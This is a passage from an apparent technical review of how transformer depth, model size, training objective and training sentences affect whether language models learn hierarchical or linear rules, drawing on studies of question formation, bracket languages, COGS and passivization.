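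Longer training doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The randomised twelve-layer networks of Mueller and colleagues went through the data up to 500 times, about twenty times as often as the language models, and never got past 50%. The networks also differed in what they had to predict. Encoder-decoder networks learn only to produce the output sentence, and the six-layer networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained this way, for the same 24 passes as the language models, also failed on English questions.

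### The inverted U

Murty and colleagues measured the share of seeds at each depth that reached an out-of-distribution accuracy above 80%. In both question formation and tense reinflection, the share was highest at intermediate depths and lower in shallower and deeper models, a pattern they call an inverted U.

The best depth seems to vary with the task. In their replication, Ahuja and colleagues followed Murty's group in using six layers for question formation and four for tense reinflection. Li and colleagues found that two-layer networks leaned further towards nesting on brackets than one- or three-layer ones, and they compare this result to the inverted U in the English tasks. But two layers was the most successful depth for brackets, while for English it was at the shallow end of the range and unsuccessful. If the same effect explains both results, it can't depend on a fixed number of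 layers.

The inverted U is at most a small part of the explanation for the earlier failures, even though those networks had either very few layers or twelve. Ahuja and colleagues trained encoder-decoder networks on question formation at seven depths from 2 to 16 layers, and none performed nearly as well as the language models.

### Tree-structuredness

Murty and colleagues then looked for an internal property of the networks that would identify the successful depths, and tree-structuredness was the one that did. It measures how closely a transformer's computation resembles that of a tree-based network, in which the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. In "the boy near the cars sleeps", for example, a tree-based network would give "near the cars" the same vector whatever the rest of the sentence was.

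The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the transformer on the whole sentence and record a vector for each stretch of neighbouring words.
2. Compute the vectors again with attention blocked, so that each stretch receives nothing from the words outside it. Measure how far each vector has moved.
3. For every possible tree over the sentence, add up the distances for the stretches that the tree treats as phrases. The tree with the smallest total is the best description of what the network does.
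4. Subtract that total from the average total for randomly chosen trees, and average the result over many sentences.

The last step is needed because a network that ignored context would have small distances for every tree. Its best tree would be no better than a random one, so it would score near zero. A high score requires some stretches to be much more self-contained than others, and those stretches must fit together into a tree.

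The researchers compared the tree-structuredness score with two simpler measures, weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and attention sparsity (the degree to which heads concentrate on a few tokens). Both kept growing during training at every depth, even where networks failed to generalise, so neither distinguished the successful networks. Tree-structuredness also rose at every depth, but it rose most at the depth where networks generalised best.

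The best-fitting trees were close to the correct grammar even in networks that kept using the linear rule. The successful networks followed their trees more strictly, and the score reflects this difference rather than whether a network has found the right tree. The near-correct trees in networks that used the linear rule fit the finding that one network can contain both rules, since a network may compute the phrases of a sentence and still choose its auxiliary by position.

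The score needs only familiar sentences, so a researcher could use it to choose a depth without held-out examples. However, its link to hierarchical generalization is a correlation over a handful of depths. Murty and colleagues did not show that raising the score makes a network hierarchical, and the score doesn't explain why eight or ten layers should produce less tree-like computation than four or six.

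Results on tense reinflection give the tree-structuredness score some independent support. Ahuja and colleagues found that encoder-decoder networks did almost as well as language models on the held-out sentences, but suspected that the encoder-decoder networks were using the first-noun shortcut. Tree-structuredness rose throughout training in the language model but stayed low in the encoder-decoder network. A simple classifier could also identify each word's grammatical category from the language model's final layer with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for the encoder-decoder network. The score therefore distinguished two networks with similar accuracy on the held-out sentences, although they also differed in design and number of layers.

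### A head that attends to the main auxiliary

Li and colleagues looked for a simpler internal sign of the hierarchical rule in 79 language models trained on question formation. They followed the training procedure in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). Each model had six layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 512, and the models differed essentially only in their seeds. After 300,000 steps, all of them answered familiar questions perfectly.

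The input ends with a marker that tells the network to form a question. The researchers looked in the first three layers for a head that, at this marker, gives more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 networks. Treated as a prediction that a network would score above 50% on held-out questions, the presence of such a head had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Those figures imply the following counts:

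| | OOD accuracy above 50% | 50% or below |
|---|---|---|
| With such a head | 45 | 14 |
| Without | 8 | 12 |

About 67% of the networks scored above 50%, so predicting "hierarchical" for every network would have had a precision of 0.67. The head is informative, since 76% of the networks with one generalised hierarchically, compared with 40% of those without. But it is a much weaker sign than the heads that track violations in brackets, which had a precision of 0.96.

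The definition may be part of the reason. In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that detects the first auxiliary passes the test as easily as one that detects the main one. More than half of the networks that failed to generalise hierarchically had a qualifying head. The bracket heads did not have this problem, because the familiar strings included many with misplaced closing brackets, which made it possible to test whether a head responded to them.

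The networks do not appear to depend on these heads. When Li and colleagues replaced the heads' attention patterns with equal weights, or with each head's average pattern, OOD accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Other heads may perform the same function, or these heads may be by-products of learning the rule.

### How firm is the inverted U?

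The 79 networks all have six layers, so they show how much the outcome varies at a fixed depth but can't show an effect of depth. If each six-layer run has a 67% chance of ending above 50%, a batch of ten seeds will usually contain four to nine successes. Murty and colleagues used ten seeds at each depth and a stricter threshold.

With only ten seeds per depth, only large differences between depths are informative. If two depths each had a 50% chance of success per seed, their counts would still differ by at least four in about 12% of comparisons, and by at least six in about 1%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why most networks of intermediate depth succeed while almost none of the shallowest or deepest do. It could explain differences between neighbouring depths, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

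Average accuracy is an even less reliable guide to the shape of a trend. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes OOD accuracy on this task as bimodal, meaning that runs cluster at two levels, so an average of 75% may come from a group in which hardly any network scores near 75%. In the replication by Ahuja and colleagues, some seeds reached 100% and others did much worse. Their average accuracy was about 70% with one head per layer, 60% with four and 76% with eight, but five seeds per setting are too few to infer a U-shaped relationship.

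The two sides of the inverted U also need different explanations. At the shallow end, two-layer networks may be unable to represent the hierarchical rule, or they may learn to prefer another rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 unambiguous questions to the original 100,000 training examples, a six-layer network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps. Repeating the experiment with two layers would help to show whether shallow networks can learn the rule at all.

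The deepest networks are very unlikely to be held back by a limit on what they can represent. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer whose output weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. A ten-layer network can therefore copy a six-layer network of the same width and leave four layers idle. If ten-layer networks generalise hierarchically less often than six-layer ones, the cause must be in training.

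Murty and colleagues kept the width fixed at 512, so size increased with depth, as in the bracket experiments. At that width, each layer adds about three million parameters, so a two-layer network has about six million and a ten-layer network roughly 31 million, excluding the word vectors. The decline could therefore be an effect of size. The range of depths also leaves out one-layer networks, so the English results cannot be compared with the sharpest contrast in the bracket experiments.

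Another possibility is that the deepest networks needed more training time. Structural grokking happens late in training, so if training stops at 300,000 steps, a network that would have changed its rule at step 400,000 is counted as a failure. Deeper networks may also have needed a different learning rate or some other change to make their training more stable.

A study of ordinary grokking shows how such settings can produce an apparent effect of depth. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks without attention on modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Four of five two-layer networks grokked, though one took until step 212,000. None of the five four-layer networks grokked. Three of five eight-layer networks grokked within 400,000 steps, but the eight-layer networks also had connections that skip layers and a step that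 rescales the vectors.

That study attributes the recovery to the added components and argues that what matters is depth combined with stable training. The comparison changes depth and design at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Transformers also normally have both components already, so adding them would not be an option for a ten-layer language model. Still, the four-layer result is a useful warning that a failure at one depth, under one set of training choices, may disappear in a deeper network trained differently.

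### Later tests at other depths

Ahuja and colleagues did not investigate why deeper language models fail on these tasks. They did vary depth in two related settings, and the results support the rising side of the inverted U more than the falling side.

The first setting was a language model whose training error counted only its predictions for the output sentence, not the input sentence. The researchers tried depths from 2 to 16 layers, and the model did best on English questions with twelve, averaging 60% OOD accuracy and scoring 100% in three of five seeds. A peak at twelve is consistent with an inverted U, but the curve's centre would have to be well beyond the ten layers at which Murty and colleagues saw hierarchical generalisation decline. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, this training method matched ordinary language modelling in some settings,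 typically those with deeper models.

The second setting was a simplified agreement task whose sentences varied very little. Ahuja and colleagues trained ordinary language models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers to choose the correct form of the main verb. At two layers, accuracy on the held-out sentences was about 0%, which is what the linear rule gives. The models with more than four layers, including the twelve-layer one, showed no clear preference for either rule. Adding layers moved the models away from the linear rule, but no depth produced hierarchical generalisation.

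*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also varied the depth of language models on question formation, using three to six layers at a width of 512. Hierarchical generalisation should become more common with depth over this range. The range does not include the eight- and ten-layer networks that would test the decline at greater depths.

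## Separating depth from model size

In both the bracket experiments and the English experiments that produced the inverted U, the deeper networks were also larger. Larger language models do better on a wide range of tasks, so a gain seen after adding layers could be due to the extra parameters rather than the depth.

### What a layer costs in width

Let d be the width of a network, L its number of layers and V the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Attention in each layer uses four matrices with d² entries each, for queries, keys, values and the combination of heads. The feedforward step usually expands each vector to 4d entries and shrinks it again, which takes another 8d². Adding the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens gives a total of about

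N ≈ 12Ld² + 2Vd

If the total number of parameters is fixed, ignoring those for the vocabulary, then Ld² is fixed, so a network with four times as many layers has to be half as wide. In the bracket experiments, where d was 64, a one-layer network would need a width of about 90 to match the two-layer networks in size and about 111 to match the three-layer ones.

Another way to offset the parameters added by extra layers is to keep d fixed and shrink only the inner width of the feedforward step. The table shows both methods for networks with as many parameters as a six-layer network of width 512, about 19 million not counting the vocabulary.

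| Layers | Width d, if everything shrinks together | Feedforward width, if d stays at 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 887 | 8,192 |
| 6 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 10 | 397 | 819 |
| 18 | 296 | 0 |

Both methods change something besides depth. If everything shrinks together, each attention step passes on less information. If only the feedforward step shrinks, attention keeps its full width in every layer but takes up a growing share of the parameters, reaching all of them at 18 layers.

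### Networks of equal size with 1 to 32 layers

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues used the feedforward method in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They built language models in three size classes, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Models in the smallest class had one to seven layers, and those in the other two had one to 32. In the 134M class, the feedforward width fell from about 36,000 with one layer to 128 with 32 layers.

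The researchers pre-trained every model to predict the next token in about 131 billion tokens of web text. They then trained each model for 10,000 further steps on each of four tasks and measured how often its output on held-out examples was exactly right:

- COGS asks for a logical formula that represents the meaning of an English sentence. Some held-out sentences put a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training had it only as a subject. Others combine familiar structures in new ways, for example by nesting clauses more deeply.
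- COGS-vf uses the same sentences with simpler formulas that contain no numbered variables.
- GeoQuery asks for a database query that answers a question about US geography.
- English passivization turns "The raven observed the newts" into "The newts were observed by the raven". In training, the noun that moves to the front is always the second one. The held-out sentences add a phrase to the subject, as in "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock", so a network that moves the second noun wrongly picks "ravens".

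The results for the 134M class are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

| Layers | COGS | COGS-vf | GeoQuery | Passivization | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 26.3% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 33.6 |
| 2 | 65.5% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 29.9% | 22.3 |
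| 4 | 71.1% | 83.6% | 78.2% | 59.3% | 19.4 |
| 6 | 74.3% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 49.4% | 18.7 |
| 8 | 72.9% | 83.7% | 73.6% | 91.9% | 18.3 |
| 12 | 73.0% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.1% | 18.1 |
| 16 | 75.0% | 83.8% | 81.1% | 93.2% | 18.2 |
| 21 | 75.1% | 84.8% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 18.3 |
| 26 | 75.4% | 84.1% | 82.1% | 98.4% | 18.6 |
| 32 | 75.7% | 84.0% | 78.9% | 94.8% | 19.2 |

On three of the four tasks, most of the gain came from adding a second layer. Petty and colleagues report that accuracy levels off at four to six layers for COGS and two to four for COGS-vf and GeoQuery, regardless of model size. Perplexity kept improving to greater depths in larger models, and was best at 5, 12 and 24 layers in the three size classes, from smallest to largest. It got worse once the feedforward step was narrower than its input vectors, because the step then has to discard information.

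Passivization has no clear depth threshold. In the 374M class, accuracy was 89.8% with four layers, 18.8% with six and 84.3% with eight. These scores come from single runs, and the isolated drop at six layers looks more like an effect of the random seed than of depth. Still, all three one-layer models scored zero, and every model with at least eight layers, or at least five in the smallest class, scored above 70%.

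Deeper models in this design also have more total attention capacity, because every layer has the same amount. In the 134M class, attention accounts for about 3% of the parameters in the layers of the one-layer model and 89% in the 32-layer model, while the number of heads rises from 8 to 256. Head count made no difference in the bracket experiments, but the heads there shared a fixed total width. Some of the benefit of depth could therefore come from using more parameters for attention and fewer for the feedforward step.

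Among models of equal size, the time per training step also grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. Since the gains from adding layers level off early, Petty and colleagues recommend shallower models than usual when the number of parameters is fixed.

### Is depth just a route to lower loss?

Deeper models also predicted text better after pre-training, which alone might explain why they generalised better. To test this, Petty and colleagues took a shallow model's final perplexity and found the saved version of each deeper model that had the same perplexity. They then trained those versions on the tasks. The deeper models still did better, up to about six layers.

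Deeper models also had lower loss on familiar examples during training on the tasks themselves, so the researchers compared models at points where this loss was equal. The deeper ones again answered more held-out examples correctly.

Both controls support an effect of depth separate from model size, but the detailed results are for COGS, with one run per condition. Almost all the benefit of depth on COGS was in sentences with familiar words in new roles, so the controls provide little evidence about whether depth helps a network choose a hierarchical rule.

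A comparison between size classes points the same way and covers all four tasks:

| Model | COGS | COGS-vf | GeoQuery | Passivization | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374M, one layer | 21.5% | 36.8% | 72.9% | 0.0% | 28.4 |
| 41M, two layers | 58.2% | 78.3% | 76.4% | 9.9% | 31.1 |
| 41M, five layers | 63.4% | 82.5% | 76.8% | 89.9% | 28.8 |

On these tasks, neither a larger size nor a lower loss makes up for having only one layer. The one-layer model has nine times as many parameters as the five-layer model and predicts text about equally well, yet it does worse on every task. It also does worse than the two-layer model, which is much poorer at predicting text.

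This doesn't show that the one-layer models learned a linear rule. An output counts as correct only if every word is right, so a model that moved the correct noun but got the other words wrong would also score zero. Passivization requires copying most of the input in a new order, and finding the next word to copy is a kind of lookup that is much easier with two attention steps.

### Compositional and hierarchical generalisation

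Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. Like hierarchical generalisation, it requires a network to handle kinds of examples it has not seen. A network that builds the meaning of a sentence phrase by phrase should be good at both.

However, a network can succeed at one without the other. It can use "hedgehog" as an object for the first time without having to choose between a hierarchical rule and a linear one. It can also move the main clause's auxiliary correctly in familiar kinds of sentence and still fail when clauses are nested more deeply than in training.

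Depth hardly helped on the structural part of COGS, which is more relevant to hierarchy. Even the deepest models in the largest class failed systematically. The required output may cause part of the difficulty. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) points out that when another group rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning, shallow transformers got some structural examples right, though not many. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) argues that it is too early to blame the transformer architecture, since most of the evidence comes from COGS and its variants.

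One structural test in COGS puts a prepositional phrase on the subject after training has shown such phrases only on the object. The held-out passives also have a prepositional phrase on the subject, and deep models usually get them right. Pre-training may have prepared the models to write these passives, since web text contains many English sentences with long subjects but few if any COGS formulas.

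Of the four tasks, only passivization tests a linear rule against a hierarchical one, but a network can solve it without using nested structure if the added phrases are all prepositional. Each sentence then has only one verb, so the network can swap whatever comes before the verb with whatever comes after it, and make "was" or "were" agree with the first noun of the result. This gives the right answer for the salamander and the peacock. High scores therefore rule out the second-noun rule, but they don't show that the model uses a hierarchical one.

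### Changing one dimension at a time

Question formation is a better test of hierarchy. Mueller and Linzen (2023) used it alongside passivization in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*. They studied encoder-decoder networks based on T5, whose standard version has 12 encoder layers, 12 decoder layers and 220 million parameters. Another group had already pre-trained variants of T5 on about 34 billion words of web text, changing one dimension at a time. Mueller and Linzen then trained each variant on the usual ambiguous examples and tested it on the held-out sentences.

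Larger models tended to do better, but size predicted performance only weakly. For question formation, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and the share of fully correct outputs was 0.51, where 1 would mean that every larger model did better than every smaller one. The researchers then put accuracy and size on the same scale and fitted a separate line for each way of adding parameters. The slope was 0.70 for adding layers, 0.25 for widening the feedforward step and 0.13 for widening the vectors.

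A shallow model had four layers in each half and the standard width of 768, while a narrow model kept all 12 layers in each half but had a width of only 256. The shallow model had more parameters, but it did no better than the narrow one on questions and significantly worse on passives.

The scores are averages over model versions saved every 500 steps during about 7,500 steps of training on the task, so a model that learned the hierarchical rule quickly would score higher than one that learned it just as well but later. The slopes may partly reflect how fast models of different depths learn.

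In further experiments, Mueller and Linzen pre-trained their own models on five million words of speech addressed to children or ten million words of Wikipedia. They didn't match the models for size, but several pairs happen to be close. The scores show how often a model moved the main auxiliary in held-out questions:

| Layers in each half | Width | Parameters | Child-directed speech | Wikipedia |
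|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 23M | 62% | 7% |
| 2 | 512 | 31M | 49% | 8% |
| 8 | 384 | 50M | 68% | 35% |
| 4 | 512 | 46M | 58% | 35% |
| 16 | 512 | 134M | 70% | 48% |
| 8 | 768 | 157M | 61% | 45% |

After pre-training on child-directed speech, the deeper model in each pair scored 9 to 13 points higher, even though it was the smaller model in two of the pairs. After pre-training on Wikipedia, the differences were at most three points, well within the variation between seeds. The researchers pre-trained each model once and repeated only the later training, so the gaps for child-directed speech are only suggestive.

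Here too, adding layers eventually stopped helping. At a width of 512, the accuracy of models pre-trained on child-directed speech rose from 49% with two layers to 73% with eight, then stayed about the same with 16. Neither this experiment nor the passivization results show the inverted U's steep decline at greater depths, but these models were all pre-trained, unlike the English networks that produced the inverted U.

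The pre-training text mattered at least as much as the architecture. The eight-layer model of width 512 chose the main auxiliary in well over half of the held-out questions after pre-training on five million words of child-directed speech. It needed 100 million words to do the same with general web text, and a billion with Wikipedia.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years appears to have tested how the number of separate layers, at a fixed model size, affects whether a transformer learns a linear or a hierarchical rule. Several come close, either in how they vary depth or in what they test.

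Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on sequences of rearrangements happen to include two network shapes of about the same size. With a standard feedforward step, 24 layers of width 512 and six layers of width 1,024 both have about 75 million parameters, but the deeper networks stayed accurate on sequences about ten times as long. Extra parameters therefore cannot explain the benefit of depth on this formal task.

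For English, looped networks offer the cleanest control for model size, because extra passes through the same layers add no parameters. In *Looped GPT-BERT*, Fan, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer network on 7.5 million words and varied how many times each input passed through it. They tested it on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

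| Passes through four layers | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP accuracy | 65.1% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 71.2% |

A network with 12 separate layers scored 70.5%, no better than a four-layer network run three times, even though the 12-layer network had about two and a half times as many parameters. So the number of attention steps seems to have mattered more than the number of parameters, and the benefit of adding steps levelled off early. However, each result comes from one seed, and the best score came at six passes when the mix of training objectives was different.

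*Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) started from a deeper network and used 100 million words, with three seeds per condition. A 12-layer network scored 75.2% on BLiMP when its layers were run once and 76.2% when they were run four times, a difference small enough to be chance. Networks with more separate layers scored lower, at 73.8% for 24 layers and 70.8% for 48, even though they had lower training loss. Training repeated the same 100 million words about ten times, so the larger networks may have memorised text instead of learning more grammar. A decline at greater depths can therefore come from having too many parameters for the data, which may also explain the falling side of the inverted U.

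BLiMP doesn't control which rules the training text supports, so neither of these studies measures a preference for hierarchy the way question-formation tests do.

The remaining comparisons match networks for size but measure only how well they predict text. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with 1 to 12 layers on simple stories and found that shallow ones stopped benefiting from extra parameters sooner. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a network with 36 layers did consistently better than one with nine, when both had about a billion parameters.

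In *DepthBench*, by contrast, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of standard transformers with about 400 million parameters rose slightly, from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32, even with a tuned learning rate. Two newer designs improved over the same range and kept improving up to 70 layers. One lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers, and the other carries several parallel copies of each token's vector through the network. The early levelling-off in standard transformers may therefore depend partly on how the layers are connected.

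## Why training settles on one rule rather than another

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, but NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT both make no errors on ambiguous bracket strings, so error alone cannot determine which rule the network learns. Researchers have proposed that this depends on how simple each rule is for the network, what the network has to predict, which examples it is trained on, how quickly and stably it learns, and what kind of structure the data contain. These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for the number of layers.

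### Simplicity measured in the weights

If two rules fit the data equally well, training may tend to find the one that more settings of the weights can produce. Wang and Murfet measure this with the local learning coefficient (λ), from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution.

The definition starts from weights at which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is at a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Then

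λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε approaches zero.

A weight that a solution doesn't use adds nothing to its coefficient λ, as two networks with two weights each show. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² and the other weight has no effect, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε shrinks the strip only by a factor of √2, so λ is ½.

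The coefficient matters for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on n examples. For two solutions A and B with losses L and coefficients λ, the log-odds are approximately

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of A are n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A. With 200,000 examples, as in the bracket experiments, a difference of 0.1 between the coefficients makes the simpler solution about 3.4 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 1 makes it 200,000 times as likely.

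Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, so it may not behave like this learner. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Taken literally, the formula predicts that nearly all networks trained on the same data will choose the same rule unless the coefficients are almost equal, yet some three-layer networks learn one rule and some learn the other. The losses also have to be very close for the coefficients to determine which rule is chosen. Over 200,000 strings, a loss difference of only 0.0001 per string adds 20 to the log-odds, while a difference of 1 in the coefficients adds about 12.

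The coefficient depends on how a particular network carries out a rule, so which rule is simpler could change with depth. The hand-built one-layer network for NESTED needs a separate test for each position, and training would have to set the weights for every test. A two-layer network can use the same test at every position. EQUAL-COUNT needs one average and one comparison at either depth. NESTED should therefore be far more complex than EQUAL-COUNT in one layer, but the gap should be much smaller in two.

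This fits the sharp difference between one- and two-layer networks, but it doesn't explain why weight decay favoured EQUAL-COUNT again at three layers. A third layer doesn't make NESTED harder to compute. Weight decay also penalises the size of the weights, which the coefficient doesn't measure.

Wang and Murfet measured coefficients only in three-layer networks. Making the comparison at one layer would take an extra step, because no one-layer network learned NESTED from ambiguous strings. Researchers could first train a one-layer network on strings that distinguish the rules, then measure its coefficient on the original ambiguous strings.

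### Adding strings that both rules reject

If simplicity decides between the rules, changing how simple each one is should change what networks learn. Wang and Murfet tested this by altering the training data. They first estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the coefficient of a trained network, by sampling slightly altered weights and comparing the loss on that string with the overall loss. They did this for 30 networks that ranged from EQUAL-COUNT to NESTED, and looked for strings that affected the two ends of the range differently. Two types stood out:

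- Almost nested strings are balanced except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`.
- Almost equal strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other and spend most of their length at a negative nesting depth, as in `)())`.

Wang and Murfet made two new data sets, one with extra almost nested strings and one with extra almost equal strings. Both rules reject both types, so the training data remains ambiguous between them. They estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on each data set and trained 100 new three-layer networks on each.

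| Training data | Expected effect | Measured effect on the coefficients | Mean OOD accuracy of new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | NESTED becomes more complex | Rose for NESTED, barely changed for EQUAL-COUNT | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | EQUAL-COUNT becomes more complex | Fell for both, and much further for NESTED | 0.497 |

With extra almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned EQUAL-COUNT, as predicted. With extra almost equal strings, more networks learned NESTED, but the coefficients did not change as predicted. The added strings were supposed to make EQUAL-COUNT more complex but instead made NESTED simpler, which still moved the gap in complexity between the rules in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method may have failed because it assumes very small changes to the data, and the actual changes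 were large.

A more direct explanation for both shifts may be that the almost nested strings made tracking nesting less useful during training, and the almost equal strings made it more useful. In an almost nested string, the nesting depth becomes negative only at the end, so a network that looks for misplaced closing brackets gets little evidence for rejecting it. In an almost equal string, most positions provide such evidence, while the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by only two. Adding other kinds of strings would help show whether the coefficient predicts anything beyond this.

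Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that three-layer networks' tendency to learn EQUAL-COUNT depends heavily on the data. It doesn't show whether one-layer networks would respond the same way.

### Predicting every word

The training objective, meaning what a network has to predict, also affects which rule it learns. Ahuja and colleagues compared language modelling with four other objectives on English questions and up to four other tasks. Two of these, sequence-to-sequence training (which uses an encoder and a decoder) and prefix language modelling (which uses a single network), train the network only to predict the output sentence. In classification, the network chooses one answer, such as which of four auxiliaries should begin the question. In cloze completion, it fills in words the researchers chose to hide.

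Only language modelling gave high out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks. Its average accuracy was roughly 76% for English questions and tense reinflection, and close to 100% for German questions and passivization. Some other objectives worked on individual tasks.

The researchers also tried the other four objectives with 2 to 16 layers. On English questions, no seed reached 100% except with prefix language modelling. Adding layers therefore didn't make up for the choice of objective in sequence-to-sequence training, classification or cloze completion.

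Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical rule is simpler when the network has to predict the whole sequence. A network that only chooses an auxiliary can learn one linear rule for that choice. A language model also has to predict how all the other words depend on one another. Using the same phrase structure for all these predictions may be simpler than learning a separate linear rule for each.

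A similar argument applies to brackets. In the balanced strings used to train a language model, a closing bracket never comes immediately after `()` at the start of a string, so even this short beginning contains evidence about order. The classifiers in the bracket experiments received only one answer for each string, but many of those with two layers still moved towards NESTED, so hierarchical generalisation doesn't always require language modelling.

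### Comparing grammars by simplicity and fit

Ahuja and colleagues made their argument about simplicity precise by comparing grammars that could have produced the training sentences. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The prior is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules, so a longer grammar has to fit the data better than a shorter one to be more probable given the data.

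One study compared four grammars for a simplified agreement task, in which the verb agrees with either its subject (the hierarchical rule) or the most recent noun (the linear rule). A context-free grammar builds phrases and follows the hierarchical rule, while a regular grammar produces sentences from left to right and follows the linear rule. The study also included a flat grammar that lists every sentence pattern and a one-state grammar that allows any category of word to follow any other.

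The more varied data set had 120 sentence patterns that fitted both rules, and the less varied one had 12. The table gives log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better. The total is the prior plus the fit.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 patterns | Fit | Total | Prior, 12 patterns | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
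| Flat list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one but needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the hierarchical grammar has the best combined score for fit and simplicity. With 12 patterns, the one-state grammar scores best because the patterns vary too little to justify a more complex grammar.

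Language models trained on sentences from these patterns behaved as expected from the totals. Models trained on 120 patterns chose the hierarchical verb form almost every time, while those trained on 12 chose it about half the time, showing no preference for either rule.

The same grammars won the comparison under all 49 versions of the prior that Ahuja and colleagues tried. An automatic search for more compact grammars narrowed the gap between the hierarchical and linear grammars on the varied data from 229 to 67 but didn't reverse it. The grammars describe the data, though, and the researchers claim only a correlation with what the networks learned, not that the networks contain these grammars.

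The calculation also doesn't include depth, so its prediction is the same for any number of layers. That prediction was wrong for the two-layer language models trained on the 12 patterns. The one-state grammar, which favours neither rule, had the best total on those data, but the models followed the linear rule almost perfectly. The researchers didn't vary depth on the 120 patterns, so it isn't known whether a two-layer model would learn the hierarchical rule there. How simple a rule is for a network seems to depend partly on the network's depth, and a comparison of grammars can't measure that effect.

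### The sentences that favour each rule

Language modelling is not enough to produce hierarchical generalisation if the training sentences are too simple. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis changed the sentences that networks had to copy while learning to form questions. In a centre-embedded sentence, a relative clause separates the subject from its auxiliary, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, the relative clause comes after the main verb, so the subject stays next to its auxiliary.

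Six-layer language models, trained with 50 seeds on each data set, strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when the copied sentences were all centre-embedded. When the copied sentences were all right-branching, or when there was no copying, none of the 50 models learned it.

These failures could have a different cause. Without centre-embedded sentences to copy, the training data contained no relative clauses on the subject, so the held-out questions were unfamiliar in more than one way. But the models also reliably learned the linear rule when the training data included a few of these clauses, in about 500 centre-embedded sentences (1% of those copied).

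The tense task gave similar results in four-layer models. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and near chance on centre-embedded ones. As that share rose to 50%, most models began to succeed on both.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis argue that centre-embedding makes a linear rule inefficient for predicting the next word. In a right-branching sentence, a model can often use the word just before the verb to choose the right verb form. A relative clause attached to the subject can vary in length and contain its own subject and verb, so the model has to track two dependencies at once.

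The training objective matters partly because a language model has to predict the auxiliary that follows an embedded clause, and whether it is "do" or "does" depends on the main subject. A sequence-to-sequence network can read the whole sentence before copying it, so it does not need to learn the agreement. Earlier sequence-to-sequence networks saw centre-embedded sentences in the copying task and still learned the linear rule. Language models trained without such sentences also failed to learn the hierarchical rule. In these question tasks, hierarchical generalisation seems to need both a language-modelling objective and centre-embedded sentences.

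### When seeds disagree

The mix of sentences also affects how consistent the results are. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis varied the proportions of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences and measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps. They defined instability as the average change from one measurement to the next.

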